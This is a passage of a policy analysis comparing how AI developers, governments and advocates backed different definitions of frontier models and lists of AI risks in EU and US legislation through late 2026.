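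The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha were among the first to sign. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development of AI. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

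All three leaders signed. Each had already published its own safety framework, and the competitive-interest view predicts that leaders will accept duties they already perform. Among the followers, Mistral signed and Meta refused, although both trailed the leaders and both released open weights. Mensch had joined other European executives that same month in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years, so Mistral's signature is weak evidence of enthusiasm.

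Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to its views on risk definitions, because the Code doesn't change which models the Act covers and much of the argument concerned copyright. Authors and publishers disliked the copyright chapter too. In its *Stellungnahme zum Kapitel Copyright der endgültigen Fassung des Praxisleitfadens für KI* (2025), the Börsenverein, the German book trade association, complained of continuing ambiguities and legal uncertainty.

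### The rules in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

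Microsoft asked for a higher compute threshold for presuming that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but Rijo's 2026 explainer still gives it as 10^25 floating-point operations.

Legislators amended the Act in 2026, after the Commission proposed a package of simplifications, the "digital omnibus", in November 2025. One of the package's main aims was to postpone duties for high-risk systems that were due in August 2026. The Act will now take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). American companies fought in 2022 to keep their models out of the high-risk class, and succeeded. Their models have been subject to binding duties since 2025, while the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed.

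The Commission's early enforcement has concerned the leading laboratories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is still unsettled whether the Act covers models that are never put on the market. Microsoft asked in 2023 for these to be exempt, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover a model that a company uses only internally. The leading laboratories all have such models, so they could also be the most exposed on this question.

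### Exemptions and burdens

The table scores the main requests. It compares those from October and November 2023 with the Parliament's text, which covered all foundation models, and Microsoft's 2025 requests with the Act and the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Request | Who asked, and where they stood | Did it exempt the proposer? | Did it burden a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class, 2022–23 | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI: at or near the front | Yes | No, it moved duties to customers |
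| Cover only the most capable models, October 2023 | Microsoft: near the front through OpenAI | No | No, it relieved smaller rivals |
| Reject a tier for advanced models, October 2023 | Google: near the front | Yes | No |
| No binding rules on models, November 2023 | France, Germany, Italy: behind | Yes, their companies | No, it exempted the leaders too |
| Concentrate on the most powerful models, November 2023 | Mistral: behind | Yes | Yes, it left only the leaders covered |
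| Raise the threshold to 10^26, June 2025 | Microsoft: own models behind | Only future models | No, it exempted some rivals |
| Ignore compute for synthetic data, June 2025 | Microsoft: own models behind | It helped | No |
| Make the original developer responsible for hosted models, June 2025 | Microsoft: a leading cloud host | Yes | Partly, since some of those developers compete with it |
| Deny open-source status to Llama 4, June 2025 | Microsoft: own models behind | No | Yes, Meta |

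Most of these requests would have eased the rules for the company or country that made them, and only two would clearly have left a rival worse off than the proposer. This count depends on which rows are included, and several rows come from one company whose papers happen to be public. Still, leaders and followers both asked for narrow definitions throughout, so it would have been hard to guess from rank alone who made which request.

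Mistral's request best fits the predictions for a follower. The two requests that fit the predictions worst came from Microsoft and the three governments. In October 2023, Microsoft asked to stay covered while smaller developers were exempted. A month later, the three governments tried to exempt OpenAI, their own companies' strongest competitor, from rules that would have burdened it.

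## Who backed which definition of a frontier model in the United States

Nearly all American legislators have defined a frontier model by its training compute and added a financial test for the developer. These definitions vary less than those in the European negotiations, so there is less variation for a company's capability rank to predict. But the same few companies have taken positions on successive bills, and in Massachusetts the leading companies openly disagreed about one provision.

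### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could also have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

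Elon Musk, who owned xAI, wrote that August that California should probably pass the bill. xAI trailed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time, and its released models were probably below the threshold. They weren't going to stay there. xAI had just started using a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia chips, each of which can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. The time such a cluster needs to reach the threshold is

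10^26 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

Musk must therefore have expected the bill to cover his own company within months. He had been warning about AI since at least 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, so concern about its risks explains his support fairly well. Competitive interest could also have played a part, because he was suing OpenAI that summer and may have been happy to see it regulated too.

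Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because of its definition. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. His stated reason differed from that of the companies that opposed the bill, which had wanted lighter duties rather than a wider definition.

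### SB 53

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but dropped most of the duties that companies had fought. In its endorsement, Anthropic contrasted the new bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the old one. It later wrote, in a post on complying with the law, that "frontier AI developers like ourselves" should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks.

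During the bill's passage, legislators raised its revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already several billion dollars, so the heaviest duties applied to it at either figure, as they did to OpenAI, Google and Meta. The change relieved only smaller developers. A leader that wanted to burden those developers would be expected to oppose the change, but Anthropic endorsed the bill with the higher figure in place. This is limited evidence of good intentions, because hardly any company had both a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue between $100 million and $500 million, so Anthropic gave up very little by accepting the change.

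Two trade associations, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Such associations include both leading and lagging companies, so their opposition is weak evidence about the effect of capability rank.

OpenAI took a middle course, asking Governor Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. In making this request, OpenAI accepted that California's definition would cover it, and sought to avoid doing the same work twice. Meta called the bill a positive step after Newsom signed it.

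CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law and the strictest bills failed. If so, a company's support for an enacted state law is weak evidence of anything, since legislators had already removed most of what it would have disliked.

### The RAISE Act and SB 315

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, regardless of their revenue. Its definition of a frontier model also included some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Unlike SB 53, it would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

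Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended version uses revenue instead of spending on compute to decide which developers have the full set of duties, which matters for well-funded start-ups. For example, a start-up that had spent $300 million on training compute and earned $50 million would have had the full set of duties under the original text, but now has only the basic duties, and only if one of its models exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

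This suited venture capital firms, which had been among the Act's fiercest critics. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in follower companies, was a major funder of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Greg Brockman, president of the leading developer OpenAI, was also a major funder and gave his own money.

Anthropic had doubts about the original Act as well. Jack Clark, its co-founder, complained in June 2025 that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations, which he considered a real risk to smaller companies. Bores replied that the Act didn't apply to small companies. Clark's complaint counts against the theory that Anthropic uses regulation to raise its rivals' costs, since he was asking for relief on their behalf. But Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid the fines itself, and focused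 on smaller companies because that argument was more persuasive.

Illinois legislators reused the California definition in SB 315, which they passed in May 2026. They added a yearly audit by an outside firm and, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, protection for employees who report emerging risks. OpenAI has since treated Illinois as the model for other states. In 2024 it had opposed SB 1047, which used the same 10^26 threshold, so the threshold was evidently not its main objection. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are much lighter duties than SB 1047's.

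### Two federal proposals in June 2026

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, in the same week as a White House executive order that uses a classified test to decide which models count. Anthropic published its framework eight days later. The table compares their scope and force, using Anthropic's text and the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
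|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | None stated | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Money test | "Large" developers, with no figure | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Who evaluates | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before release; private auditors yearly | The developer, and regularly at least one independent evaluator |
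| Power to block a release | None; the developer can go ahead if the Center misses its deadline | Several options, including an agency that can prohibit deployment or ask a court to |
| State laws | Preempted where they address the same frontier risks | Preempted only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures |

In its blueprint, OpenAI promises to avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups" but gives no criteria for which start-ups it means. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered". It compares the required audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. Whether these requirements protect OpenAI from competition depends on where the threshold is and who pays for the testing, and the blueprint specifies neither.

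OpenAI may have left out a number because it assumed that Congress would adopt the states' figures, since it describes their laws as an emerging consensus. Those figures are 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI would be well above both. A company can also leave a number out for tactical reasons, because a specific threshold gives opponents something to attack, as Anthropic discovered in October. In either case, the blueprint can't be used to test whether OpenAI's rank predicts its preferred threshold.

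Anthropic's proposal would cover few companies, because a developer would have to meet a financial threshold as well as a compute threshold. The compute threshold is a tenth of the states', so on its own it would cover many models that no American law now treats as frontier models. The following invented developers can be used to test the proposal.

| Developer | Largest model | AI revenue (all of its revenue) | AI research spending | Under the state laws | Under Anthropic's framework |
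|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^27 FLOP | $20 billion | $15 billion | Full duties | Covered |
| B | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $700 million | $600 million | No duties | Covered |
| C | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $80 million | $300 million | No duties | Exempt |
| D | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $80 million | $400 million | Basic duties | Exempt |

Only developer B is worse off under Anthropic's definition than under the states', and D is better off. If Anthropic chose the lower threshold to hurt competitors, it must have had companies like B in mind, with successful businesses and models somewhat behind the frontier. But B can afford an audit, so the cost would be unlikely to drive it out of the market. Anthropic would have hurt financially weaker competitors more by leaving out the money test.

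The framework doesn't fit the belief explanation perfectly either, because it would exempt developer D, whose model is more powerful than B's. Anthropic says only that the money test is meant to capture very large developers.

The companies disagree most clearly over the power to block a release. Under the strictest of Anthropic's options, an agency could prohibit any developer, including Anthropic, from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Its lighter option would leave every remedy to a court, and the difference between the two became important in October.

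### Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, three companies of roughly equal capability took sides on the same provision at the same time. This makes the state the best American test of whether a company's capability rank determines what it asks for.

On 16 July, the Massachusetts Senate's budget committee added a frontier AI chapter to a large economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178* (2026). The chapter copied California's definition almost exactly, with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue. It didn't require outside evaluation, but a floor amendment a week later, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks and publish the results.

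The Massachusetts Senate passed the bill on 24 July, and its *Amendment S.3228* (2026) reprints the committee's text with the changes. Section 164, which contains the AI provisions, sets three different intervals, so accounts of how often outside evaluations would happen can seem to conflict. It requires outside evaluations at least every 120 days, the developer's own risk report at least every 180 days, and a separate audit of the developer's compliance with the law every year. A developer would therefore face at least three outside evaluations a year. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, gives the evaluation interval in the passed bill as 120 days, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* gives it as four months, which is about the same.

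Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal to require independent model evaluations "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google and OpenAI opposed it. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to the provision's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, on 18 and 19 August to ask that Massachusetts copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

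The argument was about how often and how thoroughly outsiders should test the companies' models, and none of these objections concerned the definition. The law would cover all three companies under the thresholds that OpenAI had praised in June. The Massachusetts dispute therefore shows that equally capable companies can want very different duties, but not that they want different thresholds.

Rank can't explain the split, because all three companies ranked nearly the same. The setting was also the same, and all three sell access to their best models. OpenAI argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared. That argument would also apply to Anthropic, which builds models with advanced cyber capabilities. It also fits the amendment poorly, because the evaluations follow a fixed schedule and a developer could release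 a model between them without approval. Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. The reviews might still slow OpenAI by occupying its staff, or by making it more cautious because of what an evaluator might publish.

That leaves belief as the simplest explanation. Anthropic's leaders seem to think that outside evaluation is worthwhile, and OpenAI's and Google's seem to think that this version of it isn't. But the text of the Massachusetts amendment suggests a rival explanation, because it closely follows the framework Anthropic had released six weeks earlier. Under both, evaluators would assess four things in the same order: whether a developer's risk report is adequate, whether it is rigorous, whether its redactions are appropriate, and whether the evaluators disagree with its main claims. The two plans for developing a supply of evaluators are also nearly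 identical, with published standards, a possible licensing system, pooled funding and help for new organizations.

The resemblance doesn't prove who drafted the amendment, since legislators often borrow from published proposals. But it makes Anthropic's endorsement less impressive, because supporting one's own idea is easier than accepting someone else's. Anthropic had also committed earlier in 2026 to publishing risk reports every three to six months, so it would have to do little extra to meet part of the new duty. Competitive interest would explain Anthropic's support only if the evaluations hurt OpenAI and Google enough to move customers, and both companies can easily afford them. The fines, which the committee's text caps at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, would also be trivial for companies of this size.

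Anthropic employees also donated to Massachusetts state campaigns while the provision was pending (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). These donations don't separate the explanations, since employees may donate because they fear AI or because they own shares in the company.

The provision wasn't yet law in early December. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House voted 148 to 2 for a version of the bill without frontier AI rules. Negotiators from the two chambers started working on a common text on 30 July and were still negotiating on 3 December. If they don't finish by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, the whole bill lapses. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to agree.

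### Anthropic's draft bill

Two months after praising Massachusetts, Anthropic drew criticism from many of the people who had approved of that praise. The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October used the 10^25 threshold from the June framework. Sacks attacked the bill as too broad because he expected it to eventually cover start-ups. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak, though almost none of their complaints concerned which models it covered.

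Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

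The rules for evaluators were another weak point. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own qualifications, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. Anthropic had raised the same concern in June, when it warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random.

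An Anthropic spokesperson said that the October draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The compute threshold did match the framework, and the role for courts was technically among its options, but the preemption terms departed from it. In June, Anthropic said that Congress shouldn't displace state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft had much weaker rules on evaluators and would still have displaced state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. On its face, the draft would have overridden the Massachusetts evaluation requirements that Anthropic had just called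 the strongest legislation in the country.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied over the weekend in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the company would revise the preemption language to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but added that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the draft took its harm threshold from California law and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. He also said the draft left out some things Anthropic ultimately wanted.

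Hashim's explanation of the draft is more convincing than competitive interest. He sees it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted and that now wanted protection from the government. Mowshowitz adds that officials had already taken down Anthropic's Fable 5 model without any formal procedure for doing so. A company with that experience could sincerely want regulation and still want a judge to check the regulator's decisions. Competitive interest is a poor explanation because a weak blocking power would have protected OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, and a low compute threshold with light duties would do little to hurt a competitor.

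An explanation based on political setting has an advantage over the others here because the setting differed between Boston and Washington. In Massachusetts, the state couldn't use an evaluator's findings to halt a model, so Anthropic could support frequent testing without much fear. In Washington, the findings would go to a government that had recently acted against the company. The same beliefs about danger could have led Anthropic to ask for strong testing in Massachusetts and strong safeguards against the government in Washington. Those beliefs don't explain as well why it also wanted to weaken the testing there.

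### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The act grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which LawAI describes as the product of months of intense negotiation. WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) reported that some Democrats and advocacy groups had thought the June draft too soft on AI companies.

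The Act sorts developers into tiers by size, which is closer to the graduated approach of the state laws than to Anthropic's all-or-nothing test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that developers in the "large" tier and above would have to join a public federal registry and disclose who ultimately owns them. It also notes that the sponsors cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident don't require that anyone has been harmed.

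The two federal texts are similar on preemption. Both would displace laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 while leaving child safety laws alone, although only Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act requires licensed evaluators. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Bullock feared the same competition under Anthropic's draft. The two cases differ because a verifier that could lose its license has a reason not to win customers by demanding less of them.

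Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape their developers' control, and the automation of AI research, so the comparison isn't entirely one-sided. But none of his reasons for preferring either bill was about whom it covers.

### Positions and explanations

The final table covers the main definitions that an actor supported clearly enough to classify. It also includes Google, which opposed the Massachusetts evaluations without backing a definition of its own. In the other rows about leading companies, the definition would bind the company as well as its large rivals, although OpenAI's June proposal would do so only if Congress adopted the states' figures. This is partly because a minimum threshold low enough to cover the firms behind a leader also covers the leader. Most of the bills also came from legislators who meant to cover the leading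 companies, and a company that wanted to influence those bills had to accept that aim as a starting point.

The table includes few companies that trail the three leaders. Meta, Microsoft and xAI said much less about the 2026 proposals than the leaders did, so the American bills are better evidence of how the leaders differ from one another than of how they differ from those companies.

| Actor and date | Rank | Definition backed | Whom it binds | Explanation it fits best |
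|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, owner of xAI, August 2024 | Behind | SB 1047: above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Both, once they trained larger models | Belief, which he had expressed long before |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | At or near the front | SB 53: above 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Itself and large rivals | Belief or competitive interest, since it already did much of the work |
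| OpenAI, June 2026 | Front | No figures; state laws as the starting point | Both, if Congress used the states' figures | Product and setting: one national rule in place of many |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Front | Above 10^25 FLOP, plus AI revenue or research spending | Itself and rich rivals; poorer ones are exempt | Belief for the compute threshold; setting for the money test |
| Anthropic, Massachusetts, summer 2026 | Front | California's definition, with outside evaluation every 120 days | Both | Belief, though the provision resembles its own proposal |
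| OpenAI, Massachusetts, August 2026 | Front | The same definition, with Illinois's yearly audit | Both, more lightly | Belief about the value of testing, or product |
| Google, Massachusetts, summer 2026 | Front | No alternative definition; opposed the evaluations | Neither, as far as the evaluations go | Unclear |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Front | Above 10^25 FLOP, with a weak power to block | Both | Setting: fear of the federal government |
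| Sacks, October and November 2026 | No models; a venture capitalist | A threshold well above 10^25 FLOP | Leaders, but not most start-ups | Competitive interest, on behalf of start-ups |

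## Which harms are counted as AI risk

The federal proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026 list nearly the same harms. Both cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and the use of AI to automate AI research. Neither covers discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud or job losses.

Whether a law covers only catastrophes or a broader list of harms affects who has to comply with it. Suppose a bank uses a language model to rank loan applications. A law that lists only catastrophes puts no duties on the bank, because ranking applicants doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The duties fall on the few developers whose models might help someone do so. A law that also lists discrimination can apply to the bank, and to the employers, insurers and hospitals that use AI to make decisions about people.

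Whether a broad list of harms burdens deployers also depends on who the law makes responsible for each harm. If the EU's systemic-risk rules made developers assess discrimination, for example, OpenAI would have more work and a bank using its models might have less. A leading developer that wants to limit its costs should therefore oppose a broad list in a law about models, but mind it much less in a law about uses.

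Developers use broad lists of harms when the duties fall on their customers. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 16 policies in which nine developers set out what people may not do with their models. It sorted the harms in these policies and in eight government policies into 45 categories. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the categories. A usage policy has a different purpose from a proposed law, and the comparison left out the developers' separate frameworks for catastrophic risk. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic evidently recognized many harms that they later left out of their federal proposals.

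### Is OpenAI's narrow list convenient?

In the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan calls the blueprint's narrow definition of safety "the single most consequential framing choice in the document". She finds it "defensible", because it covers the harms that could be catastrophic, but also "convenient", because it shifts the burden from frontier developers to government. Most AI regulation addresses the harms that the definition omits, and those harms impose continuing costs on any company that sells a product.

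Khan is only partly right about the burden, because the blueprint would still require developers to test for the listed risks, apply safeguards and hire auditors every year. Those costs would fall almost entirely on OpenAI and its closest competitors. OpenAI's product explains the list better than competitive interest does, since none of the harms comes mainly from rivals' products. ChatGPT has a vast number of users, so duties concerning privacy or fraud would affect OpenAI's business every day, while duties concerning biological weapons matter mainly when it releases a new model.

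The blueprint's terms on state law also count against the charge that OpenAI chose a narrow list of risks for convenience. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws only where they address the same frontier risks, so a narrow list would leave states free to legislate on discrimination and privacy. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to escape such laws, it could have proposed a broad federal definition with weak duties. Khan notes that the blueprint doesn't say what rules should govern these other harms.

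Her better evidence is that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, two of the four risk areas in the blueprint. OpenAI wants the federal testing center to develop the methods with the companies it will test. Until those methods exist, the duties for these two areas would be hard to enforce.

It is also debatable whether the list is the blueprint's most consequential choice. Adding fraud to it would achieve little if a developer could release a fraud-prone model whatever the evaluator found. OpenAI didn't really invent the list either, since California had already limited its law to catastrophes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that large parts of the industry fought legislators' first attempt at this approach, SB 1047, "with all their might" despite its narrow scope.

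### What 200 large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied which AI risks companies mention in public. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and added 100 at random from the next 900. They searched 539 annual reports and other documents for 24 kinds of risk. A language model coded the passages, and people checked every classification.

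About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers also recorded each company's roles in AI. These roles overlap, since a company such as Google can build models, rent out computing power and use AI in its own products. The table gives the results for these 100 companies.

| Role | Companies | Average number of risks acknowledged | Share acknowledging discrimination |
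|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of general-purpose AI | 13 | 8.1 | 85% |
| Infrastructure provider | 25 | 4.7 | 48% |
| Developer of specialized AI | 53 | 3.8 | 49% |
| Deployer | 96 | 3.0 | 43% |

Developers of general-purpose AI named the most risks, but the order of risks by number of mentions barely changed with role. Discrimination was the most frequently mentioned risk in three of the four groups. In the fourth, 13 infrastructure providers mentioned weapons and cyberattacks and 12 mentioned discrimination. Developers of general-purpose AI mentioned dangerous capabilities, toxic content and security flaws in AI systems more often than the other groups. But only two of these 13 developers acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its designers' or users' goals, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. Only three of the 100 companies mentioned inequality or unemployment.

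Saeri and colleagues also compared these results with a survey in which 272 experts judged who was responsible for addressing each risk. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts held their role more responsible for it. The experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector was predicted acknowledgement better. For each additional point of vulnerability on a five-point scale, the share of companies acknowledging the risk was 7.4 percentage points higher.

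The study therefore supports a link between a company's role and how many risks it names, but only a weak link with which risks it names. The comparison is also coarse because 96 of the 100 companies deploy AI, including most of the developers. The category of weapons and cyberattacks also combines biological weapons with malware, so a bank worried about hackers counts the same as a laboratory worried about a pandemic.

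The study is even weaker evidence about capability position, because it excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which weren't publicly traded. Companies may also acknowledge a risk without wanting governments to regulate it. A company may mention discrimination in its annual report because it could be sued for it, but still want lawmakers to leave discrimination out of a law on frontier models.

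### How the EU's list of systemic risks changed

The EU's Code of Practice went through three drafts before the final version. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights, but the Code's drafters had to decide which risks every signatory that provides a model with systemic risk must assess.

| Version | Risks named for every such provider | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
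| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Possible further risks, such as those to public health |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated research now part of loss of human oversight, and discrimination limited to illegal discrimination | Providers must consider others, including privacy |
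| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattack; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Discrimination and privacy become optional |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |

The source for the first draft's list is the law firm DLA Piper, and the source for the second is the European Commission's own text, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Discrimination became optional in the third draft, as *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains. That paper is by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns for digital rights. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) places the change in the second draft, but that draft still lists discrimination among the selected risks.

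The drafters justified the change partly by interpreting systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" that put a model in the top tier. Under this interpretation, the list of harms depends on capability position. A less capable model can reject job applicants unfairly, so discrimination isn't specific to the frontier, but help with a sophisticated cyberattack may be. CDT replied that discrimination can also increase with capability. It cited research finding that larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against people who used it.

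The drafters also argued that other laws address these risks better, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems. CDT objected that this would leave the companies that build on a model to address the risks. A start-up making software to screen job applicants would have to look for bias, but the model's developer would have to share little about the training data. If the bias came from the model, the start-up might be unable to fix it. The drafters' argument has weakened since legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

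CDT's worry has some theoretical support. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard, presumably because the developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist, which has to do it anyway. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance. This is a mathematical result about two idealized companies, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

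It is clearer who wanted discrimination restored to the required list than who wanted it removed. CDT's open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the Future Society, objected that the third draft had also made it optional to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act sent the Commission a similar protest that March. The final Code restored a duty to look for risks to fundamental rights, so these protests may have had some effect. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the four named risks are the only ones providers must always assess. Providers have more discretion over the rest.

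Torchio and Goodger report that industry, particularly foreign companies, strongly opposed strict risk measures and repeatedly threatened not to sign. The American government supported them. The letter's signatories feared that the drafters were trimming the Code to win signatures, and quoted the drafters' explanation that they had used a framework "many companies are already using". Meta's and Google's frameworks for frontier models left out bias and discrimination. None of this evidence shows that a particular company asked for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the independent drafters had their own legal argument.

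Some companies disliked the narrow list for the opposite reason. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, complained about the selected risks in the first and third drafts. In its *EU AI Act* comments, the company said it would rather companies focus on "more immediate concerns" than try to predict technology years ahead. This position suits a platform for open models, since nobody can withdraw a published model that later turns out to help with weapons, but it is also common among researchers who doubt catastrophic scenarios.

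### Safety research as a way to influence law

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished technology that avoids a law from efforts to change the law. They think open-source releases, evaluations and alignment techniques can serve to change the law.

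They argue that a company promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has reached some dangerous level of ability, and that this promise is credible only if the tests seem rigorous. The company also tells legislators that the science of testing is too young for binding rules, so governments and universities should help develop it. On this argument, that help makes the tests seem more rigorous, and the voluntary promise begins to look like enough.

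Yew and Judge cite OpenAI's description of risk evaluation as "nascent" in 2023, and a letter on SB 1047 the following year in which Amodei gave the same immaturity as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also cite Anthropic's assurance to customers that its safety policy wouldn't alter current uses of Claude. These examples show what companies said, but Yew and Judge don't establish that any legislature abandoned a rule because of it. They also stress that the techniques may work as advertised.

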